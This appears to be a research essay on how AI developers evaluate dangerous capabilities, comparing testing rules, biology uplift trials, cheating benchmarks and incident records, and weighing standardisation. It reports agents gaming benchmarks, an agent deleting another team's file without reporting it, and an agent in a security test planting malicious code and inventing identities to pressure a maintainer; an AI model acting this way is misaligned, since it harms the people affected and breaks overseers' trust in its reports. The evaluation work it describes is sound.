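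Researchers who test AI models can avoid that problem by applying both methods to copies of the same model. They also don't need equipoise to justify the test ethically, since no patient is denied a better treatment. Documented disagreement matters here because it shows that an experiment is worth running, since some developer will have reason to change its practice whatever the result. Equipoise becomes ethically important again when the consequences fall on people, for example if a company gave half its users one safeguard and the other half a different one.

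### Choosing which differences to study

A researcher can rank differences between developers by asking three things about each.

1. **How much is at stake?** Estimate how many decisions about dangerous models would change if every developer used the same method.
2. **Does the difference survive the checks for other causes?** A difference that follows the law, budgets or tolerance for risk ranks low.
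3. **Could a test settle it?** Someone should be able to state in advance a result that would make one side change its practice.

Researchers can estimate how much a difference in practice matters before anyone knows which practice is right. Wennberg calculated that tonsillectomies cost 85 cents per resident in Maine communities with low rates and $4.55 in those with high rates. Applied to the whole country, that difference came to about $800 million.

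The overall rank should match the weakest of the three answers, because high stakes cannot make up for the lack of a test that could settle the question. The ratings below are judgements based on the 2026 records.

| Difference | Stakes | Survives the checks | A test could settle it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts and tools in capability tests | High | Partly. Developers may have different attackers in mind | Yes, by running every rule on the same models | Medium |
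| Question-based biology tests or laboratory trials | High | Partly. Cost explains some of the difference | Yes, but slowly | Medium |
| Type of evidence about automated AI research | High | Yes | Not soon. It needs developers' private records of how much models speed up their work | Low for now |
| Adding safeguards when biological risk is in doubt | High | No. Tolerance for risk may explain it | No | Low |
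| Testing a version that does not refuse | High | No. This method is known to reveal more | Already settled | Low |

The evidence about AI research is the strongest candidate for missing knowledge, but it ranks below two weaker candidates because nobody outside the companies could run the test. The last row is a failure of adoption, so it calls for pressure on developers rather than more research.

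### How many attempts and which tools a test needs

The usual formula for repeated attempts can be misleading because it assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 735 dangerous requests from real conversations five times on each of 15 models with downloadable weights. 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) reports that the models complied in about 15 percent of runs, and complied at least once in five tries with 28.8 percent of requests. The formula would have predicted 56 percent. For the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, it would have predicted 95 percent, but the actual figure was 68.3 percent.

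This is probably because a model gives in to some requests nearly every time and to others almost never. Arena measured willingness rather than ability, but success on hard tasks probably varies in the same way. Researchers therefore cannot calculate the effect of extra attempts from an average and have to measure it.

Small changes in the instructions matter too. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents one attempt each at 20 real decisions about which laboratory experiment to run next. The best two met about 41 percent of the marking criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they had not used.

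Heron's developer changed the tools, the number of attempts and the model version together, so nobody can tell which change raised Heron's score from 48 to 71 percent. A better experiment would test six models without refusal training on three kinds of task: cyberattacks, biology and AI research. Each model would try 50 tasks of each kind, 30 times under each of three conditions: no tools, ordinary software and search, and everything a specialist would use. That makes 81,000 runs, compared with 55,125 in Arena's test, though the runs in this experiment would be longer. Separately, an expert team would spend three weeks on each model, using any method they liked, to establish what it can do.

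For each model and kind of task, researchers would check whether a low-effort rule, such as ten attempts with ordinary tools, puts the model on the same side of the warning line as the expert team does. This gives 18 results per rule.

They would also have to read samples of the runs to look for cheating. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes eight recurring flaws that let agents gain points without doing the task. More attempts and more tools give an agent more chances to exploit such flaws, and the higher scores could be mistaken for greater ability. As a precaution in biology, *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends having software check what the agent has produced.

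If single attempts without tools missed several dangerous models that ten attempts with tools caught, developers that allow only one attempt should stop relying on it. If no low-effort rule matched the expert team in at least 16 of 18 cases, developers should publish scores for a range of settings and stop treating any single score as the model's ability. Even 18 matches out of 18 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 15 percent, so developers should repeat the comparison on later models. They would still have to choose which attacker to plan for, but the experiment would show how much that choice matters.

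### Whether biology questions predict laboratory results

Most developers judge biological risk partly by a model's answers to written questions, and only some run trials with people. Two studies of models from mid-2025 suggest that the choice of method matters a great deal.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some taking up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

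Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. This appears to be the trial whose early results Google used in its Gemini 3 Pro report. The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

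AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The range for the computer tasks starts at 2.63. The two ratios measure different things, but they differ too much for developers to assume that one predicts the other.

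The gap has several possible explanations. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Hands-on skill matters too, and both groups in the lab rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found from the transcripts that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Advice from 2026 models was more accurate, so a new trial could turn out differently.

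Hong and colleagues let participants switch between models from three companies. That design suits a study of what AI can do, but it cannot show whether a model with a higher score helps more. Testing that requires a separate group for each model. One group would have only the internet, and four others would each also have one of four models with very different scores on the questions. The task should be harmless and one that about half of novices can complete. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 55 to 70 percent, the trial would need about 160 people per group, or 800 in all. If only 6.6 percent could complete the task, detecting even a doubling would take about 320 people per group.

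Trials of this size are costly, and *BioTIER* (2026) adds that uplift studies are slow and ethically constrained. A cheaper first stage would be to ask all four models the questions that novices asked in 2025 and have biologists grade the advice. If all four gave equally good advice, the researchers should choose other models before hiring anyone.

The main outcome is how much each model raises the share of people who complete the task, and the secondary outcome is how many steps they reach. Researchers would compare how the models rank on the main outcome with how they rank on the questions. If the two rankings were unrelated, all four models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24.

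If laboratory success rises with question scores, developers can keep the cheap tests and use the trial to decide where to set the warning line. If it doesn't, they should stop using those scores to decide on safeguards and look for a better predictor. One candidate is the set of 100 tasks with raw experimental data in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The most urgent finding would be that a low-scoring model helped people a lot, because a developer could have released such a model with few safeguards.

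*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the developer, Reflection, gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either its own model or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, although the sample was small and one result was extreme. Data that weak cannot rule out a material effect. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it could show only which model helped more.

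### Outcomes when disasters are rare

Both experiments measure steps towards harm rather than harm itself. Heart researchers can count deaths, but nobody can wait for a biological attack to find out whether a test worked. These substitute outcomes are easier to count, but each leaves out something important.

One measured difference is in how AI agents behave on ordinary tasks. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat. It uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated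 in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

These figures are easier to compare than system cards because an outsider gives every model the same tasks. But their value as a warning rests on the assumption stated in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Nobody has enough records of serious harm to check this assumption. A model could also behave well when only storage space is at stake and badly when the stakes are higher.

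The tracker is also a poor measure of a developer's practice, since models from one company differ so much. Gray Swan gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a cheating rate of 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen a rate of 18.6 percent. Gray Swan's independence also has limits. Its paper *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises the company's methods to developers for use before release. Gray Swan keeps the benchmark questions private, but a developer that has practised on similar tests may still have an advantage.

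Refusal tests are another substitute. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Like Arena's ranking, it shows whether a model will help, but not whether that help would enable anyone to cause harm.

User reports come closer to real outcomes. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents with AI agents, of which 121 were severe. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI model sorted them, and there is no count of sessions without incidents. Without that count, a widely used model will look more dangerous than a rarely used one.

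Near misses can reveal dangers that no one had thought to test for. The UK AI Security Institute ran 122 cyber tests with seven models and found 19 actions clearly outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the tests. *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (张, 2026) reports that, in the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The Institute had opened internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use.

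Developers could make these substitutes more useful by publishing the number of serious incidents per million agent sessions. Researchers could then check whether models that cheat more in tests also cause more incidents. Even a strong correlation would apply only to the kinds of harm that happen often enough to measure.

### Whether to standardise now

The best argument for standardising now is that officials cannot enforce a limit that every company measures differently. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for US agencies to publish a common hazard scale within six months, with required safeguards at each level, like those already used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Waiting for better science leaves the choice of test to companies that profit from a reassuring result. Some good practices are also in use already. *Introducing the AI Security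 Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the safety organisation FAR.AI built its minimum standard for safeguards entirely from defences that developers already run.

The best argument for waiting to standardize is that if every developer runs the same flawed test, no conflicting result will expose the flaw, and companies may train their models to pass it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence first. Outside testers cannot yet make up for the lack of settled methods, since *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both their science and their independence.

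People with money at stake can easily attack a recommendation that rests on thin evidence, as happened with the back pain guidelines. But leaving practices to vary does not necessarily produce better evidence. Surgeons used different rules for tonsillectomy for half a century without learning which was best, because nobody had properly recorded and compared the results. Variation among AI developers will be just as uninformative if they do not publish their methods.

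The case for a common rule is strongest where one practice is known to work better, such as testing a version of the model that does not refuse. For open questions, such as how many attempts to allow, regulators could require every developer to report its settings and run one shared test alongside its own. The shared test should have an expiry date, so that officials have to replace or defend it when there is better evidence.
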